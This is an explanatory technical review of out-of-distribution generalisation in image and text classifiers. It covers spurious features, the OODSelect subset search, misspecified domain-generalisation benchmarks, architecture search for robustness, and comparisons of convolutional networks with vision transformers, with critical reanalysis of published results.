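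If the shift in each feature varies independently around its average with spread σ, the probability that an example with a positive score falls to zero or below is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

For example, if τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the bound is 22% with 50 nuisance features and 99% with 100. It rises because the push grows in proportion to n, while the random variation in the score grows only with √n.

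This also explains why more data may not improve OOD accuracy. At a fixed rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier uses more nuisance features. In simulations with linear classifiers, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but with noisy labels they lowered OOD accuracy.

The result depends largely on the second condition. In the Gaussian model of the previous section, the small pushes mostly cancel out because the shift has a random direction. Sanyal and colleagues argue that exact cancellation is unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough when n is large. A shift that lowers every score also makes correct negative answers safer. With balanced classes, it would push accuracy towards 50%, unless the shift moves different examples in different directions, a case Sanyal and colleagues also cover.

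### Searching for hidden subsets with OODSelect

The reversed slice in the cows and camels example is easy to test because its contents are known. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for searching for such slices when their contents are unknown. It looks for a subset of S examples on which ID and OOD accuracy are most negatively correlated across models.

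1. Train many different models on the same data, measure their ID accuracies and convert these to probits.
2. Test every model on every OOD example. Set Zᵢⱼ to 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and to 0 if it does not.
3. Give each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. The accuracy of model i on the selection is then Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ, which is also converted to a probit.
4. Use gradient descent on the weights to minimise corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selection) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

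The first term in step 4 is the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising one. The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to S, and λ sets its strength.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. The image models ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the method and 20% to measure the final correlations.

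For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset tried that had a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower. It also gives Spearman's correlation, which uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| OOD test set | Models | All OOD examples | Examples in subset | Share | Pearson, all examples | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
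| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77.0% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47.3% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 40.9% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30.1% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27.0% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
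| Terra Incognita, wildlife at a new camera | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 24.5% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6.4% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The shares are calculated from the counts. Salaudeen and colleagues give slightly different percentages in places, such as 75% for the X-rays and 8% for PACS. For the X-ray subset, their plot shows the correlation falling from 0.86 to −0.60, but their full list of results gives −0.46. Both are negative, and the negative correlation is much stronger in smaller subsets, at −0.99 for 30,000 X-rays.

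The result for PACS is weak because the subset is small, the Pearson correlation only just reaches the threshold, and the rank correlation is positive. The rank correlation is also positive for hospital 5, so a minority of models with unusual accuracies may explain the negative Pearson correlation there. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their findings, which is true for the X-rays and the comments but not for every dataset. In the NeurIPS conference version, they claim only that the positive line "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples.

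### Could an optimiser always find such a subset?

A test set of 70,000 images has so many subsets that an optimiser might find one with a negative correlation by chance. The best evidence against this is that the correlation persisted for held-out models, which were not used to select the subset. If the selection had exploited chance errors, the correlation should have largely disappeared for these models. For the X-rays, it also persisted when the selection and test models came from different families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. It was weaker, however, which suggests that families differ somewhat in the spurious features they learn or in how they use them.

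Random subsets of the same sizes mostly kept the positive correlation of the full test set, so sampling alone does not produce the effect. To check whether OODSelect merely finds hard examples, Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the examples that most models misclassified. They describe the correlation on these examples as close to zero, which is true of most of the smaller subsets. But it reached −0.51 for hospital 5 and −0.44 for the X-rays, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect on the X-rays at the same subset size. For 2,500 images from hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74 on the hardest examples and 0.26 on those chosen by OODSelect. Difficulty therefore explains little of the X-ray result, but it may explain much of the result for hospital 5.

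None of these controls shows that the shift caused the inverse subset. In the cow and camel example, the background suggests the wrong animal in 5% of ID photographs. A model that relies more on the background does worse on those photographs, even without a shift. An optimiser could select them and then add photographs with typical backgrounds until the two effects cancel out. If shape and background are wrong independently of each other, the subset can grow to 20% of the ID test set before the correlation stops being negative. The same procedure could select up to 54% of the OOD data with a 10% reversed slice.

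The sizes in the table therefore overstate how many examples have a misleading feature. In this example, the background is wrong for only 13.5% of the OOD photographs. Running OODSelect on an ordinary ID test set would give a baseline, and the difference between the two sizes would indicate how much the shift contributes.

It is also difficult to tell what the selected examples have in common. In Terra Incognita, the selection includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images include centred bobcats in daylight. This fits the idea that models rely on features of daylight photographs. The chest X-rays come with medical records, and Salaudeen and colleagues found significant differences between the subset and the full set in sex, race, support devices and one group of pleural conditions. At least one of these differences was modest, as the share with those pleural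 conditions was 61% in the full set and 68% in the subset. They also used AI models to describe the subsets, but they do not consider the descriptions reliable. One description for VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

Mislabelled test images could produce the same pattern without any spurious feature. In a task with two classes, the right answer to a mislabelled image counts as an error, so measured accuracy on such images falls as models improve. The pattern would also appear in held-out models.

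Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models trained on captioned images, without further training on these datasets. The correlations between their accuracy on the ID data and their accuracy on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This does not show that such models avoid spurious features, because both sets may be OOD for them, or both may have been in their training data.

### Benchmarks that do not test for spurious features

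Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, with careful tuning, did as well on DomainBed as methods designed for domain generalisation. Many of those methods try to stop a network from using spurious features, so the result was puzzling. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the benchmarks. If the spurious features in the training data still help prediction on the test data, a network gains no accuracy by ignoring them. They call such a benchmark misspecified as a test of robustness to spurious features.

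An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives the condition for a suitable benchmark. The relation between the spurious features and the label must either reverse in the test data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. In the example of cows and camels, the background must indicate the correct animal in less than 75% of the OOD photographs. A test set in which the relation is reversed for a 10% slice of the photographs fails the condition, because the background still indicates the correct animal in 86.5% of them overall. When a benchmark meets the condition, the strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy disappears.

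Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show a positive linear relation between IID accuracy and accuracy under shift. Only a few were well specified. They recommend looking for natural interventions, events such as a pandemic that change the usual relations in the data.

Colored MNIST is designed so that higher IID accuracy can go with lower accuracy under shift. In two of the standard version's three domains, colour agrees with the label, with strengths of +90% and +80%. In the third, the relation is reversed, at −90%. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls this a correlation shift, as distinct from a diversity shift, in which new kinds of input appear. Most earlier datasets mainly had diversity shifts.

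The choice of training domains also matters, because a reversed test set reveals reliance on colour only if the training data contain nothing like it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on the two positive domains and badly on the reversed one. Adding a training domain at +70% did not remove this gap. Adding one at −80% removed most of it, because the training data then included both directions of the correlation between colour and label.

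One objection is that a feature is not spurious if it still helps on average in the OOD data. This is reasonable if only average accuracy on data like the test set matters, and a benchmark on which IID and OOD accuracy rise together is then a fair test. The objection is less reasonable in medicine. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model could score well on average and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated.

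Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without a positive linear correlation between IID accuracy and accuracy under shift. But a benchmark without this correlation may still be poorly specified, because dependent test images or added noise can also weaken the correlation, as the previous section described.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues propose using the OODSelect subsets to evaluate new methods. For comparing architectures, these subsets have the same drawback as ImageNet-A, because the selection depends on the errors of particular models. An architecture family that was not used in the selection may do better on a subset simply because it makes different mistakes.

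## What selecting an architecture for IID accuracy costs

Automated searches often compare candidates whose ID accuracies are too close to predict which will do better under shift, even though the two accuracies are positively correlated overall. In the largest experiment on searched architectures, the candidates with the best ID accuracy were generally not the best under shift. Selecting by ID accuracy probably lost about one percentage point of accuracy under shift on average, and some of that may be measurement error.

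### How an automated search ranks architectures

Fully training every candidate architecture usually takes too much compute, as Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri explain in *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of search methods. One-shot search avoids this by training a single large network, called a supernet.

1. The researcher defines a search space, the set of allowed architectures, such as vision transformers with 12 to 14 layers and one of three widths.
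2. They build a supernet that contains every architecture in the space as one of its parts.
3. They train the supernet once.
4. To test a candidate, they take the matching part out of the supernet, together with the weights it already has.
5. They rank the candidates by accuracy on validation images, normally a random part of the training data, and keep the best.

Training-free proxies, which are scores computed for each candidate before any training, take even less compute. *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples, SNIP and GraSP, which use gradients to measure how sensitive a network is to its individual connections. The number of parameters (weights) can also serve as a proxy.

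Researchers usually judge a proxy by Kendall's tau, which measures how well two orderings of the same models agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The proxy orders a fraction (1 + tau)/2 of model pairs correctly, so a tau of 0.46 means 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The OoD-ViT-NAS benchmark

Ho, Vo and colleagues built the OoD-ViT-NAS benchmark for *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They took 1,000 random architectures from each of three supernets that other researchers had designed for ID accuracy (AutoFormer-Tiny, AutoFormer-Small and AutoFormer-Base) and tested all 3,000 on the ImageNet validation set and eight OOD datasets.

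Five of these were ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-D. ImageNet-P contains sequences of slightly altered photographs, and Stylized ImageNet contains photographs redrawn in artistic styles. ImageNet-O tests whether a model can detect objects from unfamiliar classes, so it is not scored by ordinary accuracy.

The table gives the range in each search space, meaning the best candidate's accuracy minus the worst candidate's, in percentage points.

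| Search space | ID range | Average OOD range | Range on ImageNet-D images with unusual materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFormer-Tiny | 1.06 | 3.81 | 8.99 |
| AutoFormer-Small | 2.25 | 4.86 | 8.50 |
| AutoFormer-Base | 0.56 | 2.74 | 8.72 |

The largest range on any shift was 11.85 points. Ho and colleagues give the average ID range as 1.39 points, although the three ranges in the table average 1.29. They conclude that architecture has a considerable effect on OOD accuracy, and compare these ranges with a gain of 1.9 points from a recent training method. The comparison favours architecture because each range is measured from the worst of 1,000 candidates, which nobody would have chosen.

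A better measure of what this selection sacrifices is the gap in OOD accuracy between the candidate with the best ID accuracy and the one with the best OOD accuracy. Ho and colleagues divided the AutoFormer-Small candidates into 30 intervals by number of parameters and picked the one with the best ID accuracy in each. They found that these architectures were generally suboptimal under shift, but did not report the average gap.

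The ranges allow a rough estimate. If ID and OOD accuracy are normally distributed with correlation r, the best OOD candidate is about half the OOD range above the average. The best ID candidate is expected to be only r times as far above it, so

expected loss ≈ (1 − r) × half the OOD range.

With r = 0.5, the loss is 1.0 points for Tiny, 1.2 for Small and 0.7 for Base. Even with r = 0, it would be only 1.9, 2.4 and 1.4 points respectively. The estimate is crude, partly because OOD accuracies in the Small space form two clusters instead of a normal distribution.

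Ho and colleagues also found that the range of OOD accuracy in the Small space widened as the ImageNet-C corruptions became more severe. They infer that architecture matters more under stronger shifts. However, part of the widening follows from the probit scale. Candidates that span 2.25 points around 81% accuracy would span 3.3 points around 50%, even if their distances in probits stayed the same.

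### Restriction of range and sampling error

Ho and colleagues describe the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy as "not very high". It was strongest on ImageNet-P, whose images differ least from ordinary photographs. Miller and colleagues found almost perfect correlations, but the models they compared differed far more in accuracy, so the two results are compatible.

If OOD accuracy rises by one point for each point of ID accuracy, and models deviate from this line with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then R² = s²/(s² + 0.5²), where s is the standard deviation of ID accuracy across the models.

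| Models compared | s | Departure from the line | R² | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different models | 10 points | 0.5 points | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| Candidates from one search space | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.26 | 0.34 |

We would expect a value of about 0.3 points if 1,000 candidates span two points. The line is equally accurate in both rows, but candidates in the second row differ from each other by less than they typically deviate from the line. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Within one search space, ID accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of OOD accuracy.

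Sampling error weakens the correlation further. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error on 50,000 test images is √(0.8 × 0.2/50,000), or about 0.2 points. If 1,000 equally good candidates had independent errors of this size, their scores would span about 1.2 points. The Base candidates span only 0.56 points, so their errors cannot be independent. All the candidates were tested on the same images, and an unusually hard set lowers every score. This shared error does not affect the ranking, but the remaining differences are so small that much of the ranking may still be due to chance.

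Chance has more effect on the smaller OOD test sets. In an example from Ho and colleagues, one candidate correctly classified 16.2% of the ImageNet-D images with unusual materials. If those images are a third of the dataset's 4,835, the standard error is 0.9 points. If the candidates share as much of their error as they do in the Base space on ID data, chance could still account for up to about three points of the nine-point range.

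### The limits of shared weights

One-shot search assumes that candidates would rank in the same order if each were trained separately. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with inherited weights were about as accurate as networks trained alone, or better. But similar accuracy does not guarantee the same ranking when the ID accuracies of all 1,000 candidates lie within one or two points. If separate training moved each candidate up or down by half a point, many pairs would change places. Týbl (2025), in *Universal Neural Architecture Space*, calls rankings from one common kind of weight-sharing supernet unreliable, and Zhou and colleagues also report that sharing weights makes rankings inconsistent.

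The 3,000 candidates also come from only three trained supernets. If a supernet has learned to rely on a spurious feature, its candidates will probably tend to rely on it too. Training them separately might therefore produce larger differences in OOD accuracy. It might also produce smaller ones, since some candidates may do badly only because the supernet trained their part of the weights less well. Training a sample of candidates separately, with several random seeds each, would help distinguish these possibilities.

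### Width, depth, heads and MLP ratio

Embedding dimension, or network width, is the number of values that represent each image patch. It had the strongest relation with OOD accuracy of the design choices in OoD-ViT-NAS. In the Small space, its tau with OOD accuracy was 0.65 when the other choices were held approximately fixed. Most candidates with an embedding dimension of 320 were in the less accurate cluster, while those with 384 or 448 tended to be in the more accurate one.

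Across the benchmark, the correlation was only 0.19 for depth (the number of layers), 0.09 for the MLP ratio (which sets the size of the fully connected network in each layer) and 0.07 for the number of heads (the attention computations that run in parallel).

Restriction of range affects this comparison too. In the Small space, the largest embedding dimension is 40% above the smallest, but the deepest network has only 17% more layers than the shallowest. The number of heads and the MLP ratio can differ from layer to layer, and Ho and colleagues averaged each over all layers, so random differences mostly cancel out. With 13 layers and equally likely options, the standard deviation is about 3% of the mean for the average MLP ratio and 4% for the average number of heads, compared with 14% for embedding dimension. The low correlations are therefore not evidence that heads and MLP ratio are unimportant.

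Ho and colleagues also trained versions of a standard transformer, ViT-B/32, separately on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on ImageNet-R. Training the versions separately avoids the problem of shared weights.

| Change to ViT-B/32 | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 million | 41.58% |
| Embedding dimension from 768 to 840 | 98.6 million | 48.28% |
| Heads from 12 to 128 | 87.5 million | 43.47% |
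| Layers from 12 to 16 | 115.9 million | 37.80% |
| Larger fully connected networks | 101.7 million | 42.61% |

The wider version also beat the much larger ViT-L/32, which has 305.6 million parameters and scored 44.33%. Width helped less in Swin, another transformer. A widened Swin-T scored 48.28%, compared with 47.77% for the deeper Swin-S, which has almost the same number of parameters.

Ho and colleagues suggest that wider networks learn more fine detail. In support, they found that wider candidates did better on ImageNet-R images filtered to keep mainly fine detail. But they give no ID accuracies for the separately trained networks, so greater width may have made them more accurate in general. A gain of 6.7 points from 9% more width is also surprisingly large, and repeated training runs would show how much of it is due to chance.

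### How well training-free proxies predict OOD accuracy

The next table gives Kendall's tau between each proxy and the accuracy of the candidates in OoD-ViT-NAS, as an average followed by its spread.

| Proxy | Original purpose | Tau with ID accuracy | Tau with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraSP | ID accuracy of convolutional networks | 0.15 ± 0.20 | 0.12 ± 0.16 |
| SNIP | ID accuracy of convolutional networks | 0.38 ± 0.30 | 0.29 ± 0.23 |
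| MeCo | ID accuracy of convolutional networks | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| CroZe | Adversarial robustness of convolutional networks | 0.38 ± 0.30 | 0.30 ± 0.22 |
| Jacobian | Adversarial robustness of convolutional networks | 0.11 ± 0.15 | 0.08 ± 0.12 |
| DSS | ID accuracy of transformers | 0.42 ± 0.35 | 0.34 ± 0.24 |
| AutoProx-A | ID accuracy of transformers | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.33 ± 0.24 |
| Number of parameters | None | 0.46 ± 0.33 | 0.36 ± 0.23 |
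| Number of arithmetic operations | None | 0.47 ± 0.34 | 0.35 ± 0.23 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the proxies are effective at predicting ID accuracy but largely ineffective at predicting OOD accuracy. The table supports only the claim about OOD accuracy. DSS puts 71% of pairs in the right order for ID accuracy and 67% for OOD accuracy, and both results are modest. The spreads are also large. For ID accuracy, they can only come from differences between the three search spaces, so a proxy that works in one space may be nearly useless in another.

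The number of parameters and DSS correlate less strongly with OOD accuracy than with ID accuracy, mostly because of a single dataset, ImageNet-D, where the correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy is −0.08. Without ImageNet-D, the average OOD correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.42 for the number of parameters and from 0.34 to 0.40 for DSS, close to their ID correlations of 0.46 and 0.42. The number of parameters correlates somewhat more strongly with accuracy on ImageNet-A (0.59) and ImageNet-R (0.48) than with ID accuracy, but less strongly with accuracy on ImageNet-C (0.27).

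More surprisingly, counting parameters or operations did at least as well as every specialised proxy. The lead over DSS is small compared with the spreads, but the finding is not limited to shifted data or transformers. Týbl cites a critique of the NAS-Bench collections of convolutional networks, which found that parameter count was the strongest predictor of accuracy there too.

### Lightweight models across datasets

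An architecture chosen on one dataset may also be a poor choice for another, even after retraining on it. *Beyond ImageNet* (Zhang, Ding and Liu, 2025) tested this with 11 small models for mobile devices, most with about 2.5 million parameters. Every model was trained from scratch on each of seven datasets. Each model's training and test data came from the same dataset, so the experiment measures how well a choice of architecture transfers, not accuracy on shifted test data.

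They conclude that ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy on specialised datasets. However, they trained on Imagenette-160, a small ten-class subset, rather than the full ImageNet set. The ConvMixer model scored highest on this subset. The table, calculated from their results, shows how well the ranking on Imagenette matched the rankings on the other datasets, and how much accuracy would have been lost by choosing ConvMixer.

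| Dataset | Tau with Imagenette accuracy | Best model's accuracy | ConvMixer's accuracy | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 95.19% | 94.52% | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 78.79% | 77.58% | 1.21 |
| HAM10k, skin lesions | 0.16 | 80.64% | 80.64% | 0 |
| Stanford Dogs, 120 breeds | 0.49 | 63.78% | 54.81% | 8.97 |
| MiniPlaces, scenes | 0.42 | 61.14% | 58.36% | 2.78 |
| MIT Indoor-67, indoor scenes | 0.45 | 59.74% | 57.82% | 1.92 |

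The large loss on dog breeds results from a near-tie on Imagenette, where EfficientNet was only 0.43 points behind ConvMixer, less than the standard error of 0.5 points on the 3,925 test images. Choosing EfficientNet would have led to no loss on three of the six datasets, a loss of less than 0.1 points on two, and a loss of 1.2 points on the skin lesions. When two candidates are this close, both are worth testing on data from the intended use.

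Restricted range also partly explains the low correlation for skin lesions. Seven of the 11 models scored within one point of each other on that dataset, where the standard error is about 0.7 points.

Zhang, Ding and Liu suggest that automated search may have tailored some models too closely to their original dataset. Their main example is TinyNet, which reached 85.3% on Imagenette but only 29.6% on dog breeds. However, TinyNet was second best on both CIFAR-100 and MiniPlaces. EfficientNet, the most consistent model, also came from an automated search. A training problem specific to the dog dataset could explain TinyNet's low score there just as well.

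### Searches that target OOD accuracy

Selecting for ID accuracy is not the only option. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-OoD*, searched for convolutional networks that would do well on artificially shifted images. Gambella and colleagues describe this as the first search method designed explicitly for domain generalisation. It repeats three updates:

1. Adjust the supernet's weights to reduce its loss on ordinary training images.
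2. Adjust an image generator, which alters the training images, to increase the supernet's loss on the altered images. Extra loss terms keep each object's class recognisable.
3. Adjust the choice of operations in the architecture to reduce the loss on the altered images.

Bai and colleagues compared the result with ordinary searches on NICO, a set of animal and vehicle photographs whose contexts differ between training and test.

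| Method | Average OOD accuracy on NICO |
|---|---|
| Random architectures | 78.68% |
| DARTS, an ordinary search | 79.61% |
| SNAS, an ordinary search | 83.00% |
| ISTA-NAS, an ordinary search | 83.63% |
| NAS-OoD | 85.16% |

Searches that selected for ID accuracy also improved OOD accuracy. ISTA-NAS achieved about three-quarters of NAS-OoD's gain over random architectures, so selecting for ID accuracy here left OOD accuracy about 1.5 points below NAS-OoD's. Even that difference is uncertain, because NAS-OoD scored only 83.86% without one of the generator's extra loss terms.

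An architecture that does well under one shift may do badly under another. Bai and colleagues took architectures found by searching on other datasets and retrained them to recognise fingerprints from unfamiliar phone sensors. One found on ordinary photographs reached 98.40%, almost as good as the 98.77% from a search on the fingerprints themselves. One found on vehicle photographs reached only 90.73%, below the 93.05% of an ordinary ResNet-18.

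### Search methods in 2026

Many new search methods still score candidates only on IID data. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a starting architecture and a search space, which a conventional algorithm then explores. The method beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, but it selects candidates by ordinary validation scores. Zhou and colleagues likewise judge their training-free proxy by how well it predicts ordinary test accuracy. Gambella and colleagues argue that accuracy on IID data is not enough, but most of the robust search methods in their survey address other problems, such as adversarial changes and hardware noise.

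Two projects from early 2026 depart from this practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026) searched for networks that predict physical processes such as heat flow. They scored each candidate after recalculating its last layer from the governing equations, and the best candidates were not those with the lowest training loss. On a diffusion problem, the selected network's error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046 under new starting conditions, while the errors of two purely data-driven networks rose by orders of magnitude. The architecture explains only part of this result, because the selected network also uses the equations at test time. The validation tasks still came from the training distribution.

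*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) scored candidate activation functions, the simple non-linear functions that a network applies between its layers, on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A language model proposed each function as code. The researchers then trained small networks with it on artificial problems and measured the error on inputs outside the training range.

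One of the discovered activation functions, a variant of GELU, transferred well. It scored 0.887, compared with 0.862 for ReLU, on a benchmark of algorithmic tasks with larger inputs than in training, and it was also slightly better on ImageNet.

Another activation function, "turbulent", had less than a third of ReLU's OOD error in the search but reached only 61.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.5% for ReLU. It used statistics of the whole batch, which let it fit peculiarities of the artificial data. A search can therefore overfit its OOD validation data just as it can overfit IID data, so researchers need to test the selected architecture on a shift not used in the search.

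## Convolutional networks, transformers and other families on shifted images

In 2021, several teams reported that transformers lose less accuracy on shifted images than convolutional networks. Later work attributed much of that advantage to differences in training, and most of the rest to design details that a convolutional network can adopt. Among recent networks of similar size with the same pretraining data, the best of each family mostly differ by less than four points of accuracy, and either family can score higher.

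### The reported lead of transformers

*Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared DeiT, a vision transformer that needs no training images beyond ImageNet, with BiT, a convolutional network built on ResNet-50. DeiT-S, the small version of DeiT, has 22 million parameters, and BiT has 23 million. The paper grouped shifts by what changes in the picture.

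| Shift | What changes | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The surroundings of the object | ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto other backgrounds |
| Corruption | Individual pixels | ImageNet-C |
| Texture | The surface pattern of the object | Stylized ImageNet, and "cue-conflict" images that give an object the texture of another class |
| Style | Texture, colour and often shape | ImageNet-R, and DomainNet, which has photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches |

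The transformers had no more parameters than the convolutional networks but were more than 5 percentage points ahead under most types of shift. Renditions were a partial exception, because most of the transformers were more accurate than BiT on ImageNet-R but had about the same accuracy gap.

Zhang and colleagues think transformers lead because they rely more on shape, and less on texture and background, than convolutional networks do. A painter or a bad camera changes an object's texture more easily than its shape, so a network that relies on shape should lose less accuracy.

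But the two families were also trained differently. The transformers were trained for 300 passes through the data and BiT for 90, with a different optimiser. Zhang and colleagues trained a second BiT with DeiT's data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which raised BiT's accuracy on corrupted images by about 4 points. Most of the transformers were still more accurate, but the other differences in training remained. DeiT-S also had higher ID accuracy than either version of BiT, so some lead under shift would be expected from that alone.

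Their own results on DomainNet suggest how much training can matter. Over seven pairs of domains, DeiT-S averaged 43.2% on the new domain and BiT 36.8%. The team then used a self-supervised method to adapt both networks to unlabelled images from the new domain. DeiT-S rose to 47.4% and BiT to 45.0%, so DeiT-S's lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4.

### Matched training recipes

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) made a closer comparison by training DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for 100 epochs each. They got almost the same ImageNet accuracy from both, so any difference between the models on shifted images is a difference in effective robustness. They then varied ResNet-50's training recipe to see how much of the difference would disappear. The ImageNet-C column gives error relative to AlexNet's, which is set to 100, so lower is better.

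| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The best recipe kept ResNet's usual optimiser and added two kinds of augmentation: RandAug, which applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images. It reduced DeiT's lead from 9.0 to 5.9 points on ImageNet-A, from 9.9 to 4.3 on ImageNet-C and from 4.7 to 2.2 on Stylized ImageNet. The recipe therefore removed a third of the lead on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two sets, although Bai and colleagues describe its effect as subtle.

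The remaining 5.9 points on ImageNet-A probably overstate the difference between the families, because the photographs in that dataset were chosen to fool ResNet-50 networks. In a longer experiment of 300 passes, Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S with the larger ResNet-101, which had about the same ImageNet accuracy (80.2% against 79.9%). DeiT-S led by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized ImageNet. In a bigger pair, DeiT-B led ResNet-200 by 4.1, 2.8 and 4.3 points on the same three datasets.

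Bai and colleagues credit the transformer's remaining lead of a few points to its "self-attention-like" architecture, and support this with two more experiments. In the first, they trained each network to imitate the other's outputs, a method called distillation. ResNet-50 reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A with DeiT-S as its teacher, while DeiT-S reached 10.9% with ResNet-50 as its. In the second, they fed the output of a small ResNet into a small DeiT. Trained with the same recipe, this hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-S.

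Both experiments suggest that something in the transformer's design is responsible, but they don't show that it is attention, because DeiT differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways, including how it first processes the image and how many normalisation layers it has.

### Convolutional networks with features of transformers

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tested some of those other differences. They trained every network with the same 300-pass DeiT recipe and kept the amount of computation close to that of DeiT-S. Starting from ResNets with more modern building blocks, they added three features without adding attention:

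1. The first layer cuts the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, as a vision transformer does. An ordinary ResNet starts with small overlapping filters.
2. The later filters cover up to 11 × 11 positions, up from 3 × 3, so that each layer combines information from a wider area.
3. Each block has one normalisation layer and one activation function, down from three of each.

The table shows the results for the most successful of their four block designs.

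| Network | ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Modernised ResNet | 79.7% | 12.9% | 47.9 | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| … with 16-pixel patches only | 77.9% | 17.0% | 43.9 | 44.6% | 32.0% |
| … with fewer normalisation and activation layers only | 80.5% | 14.3% | 45.0 | 47.2% | 33.1% |
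| … with all three features | 79.2% | 20.2% | 40.9 | 48.7% | 35.2% |

With all three features, each of the four designs beat DeiT-S on all four shifted test sets, so attention is not necessary for the robustness DeiT showed. The starting networks were much less robust than DeiT-S only on the first two shifts, although Wang and colleagues describe them that way in general. The modernised ResNet in the table already beat DeiT-S on renditions and sketches.

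The patches are an exception to the positive linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. They lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points but improved results on all four shifted sets. Wang and colleagues tried a more elaborate first layer made of small convolutions, which gave higher ImageNet accuracy than patches but mostly worse results under shift. Changing a single component can thus move a network off the trend, although changing the whole architecture rarely did so in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

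These scores are probably slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen filter sizes and layer positions using the same shifted test sets. But this selection is unlikely to explain gains of four to seven points, and the results varied little across three training runs.

### How pretraining affects the comparison

Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before a shorter round of training on the task itself, called fine-tuning. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) point out that one earlier comparison used transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, but convolutional networks trained only on the standard 1,000 classes. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the data.

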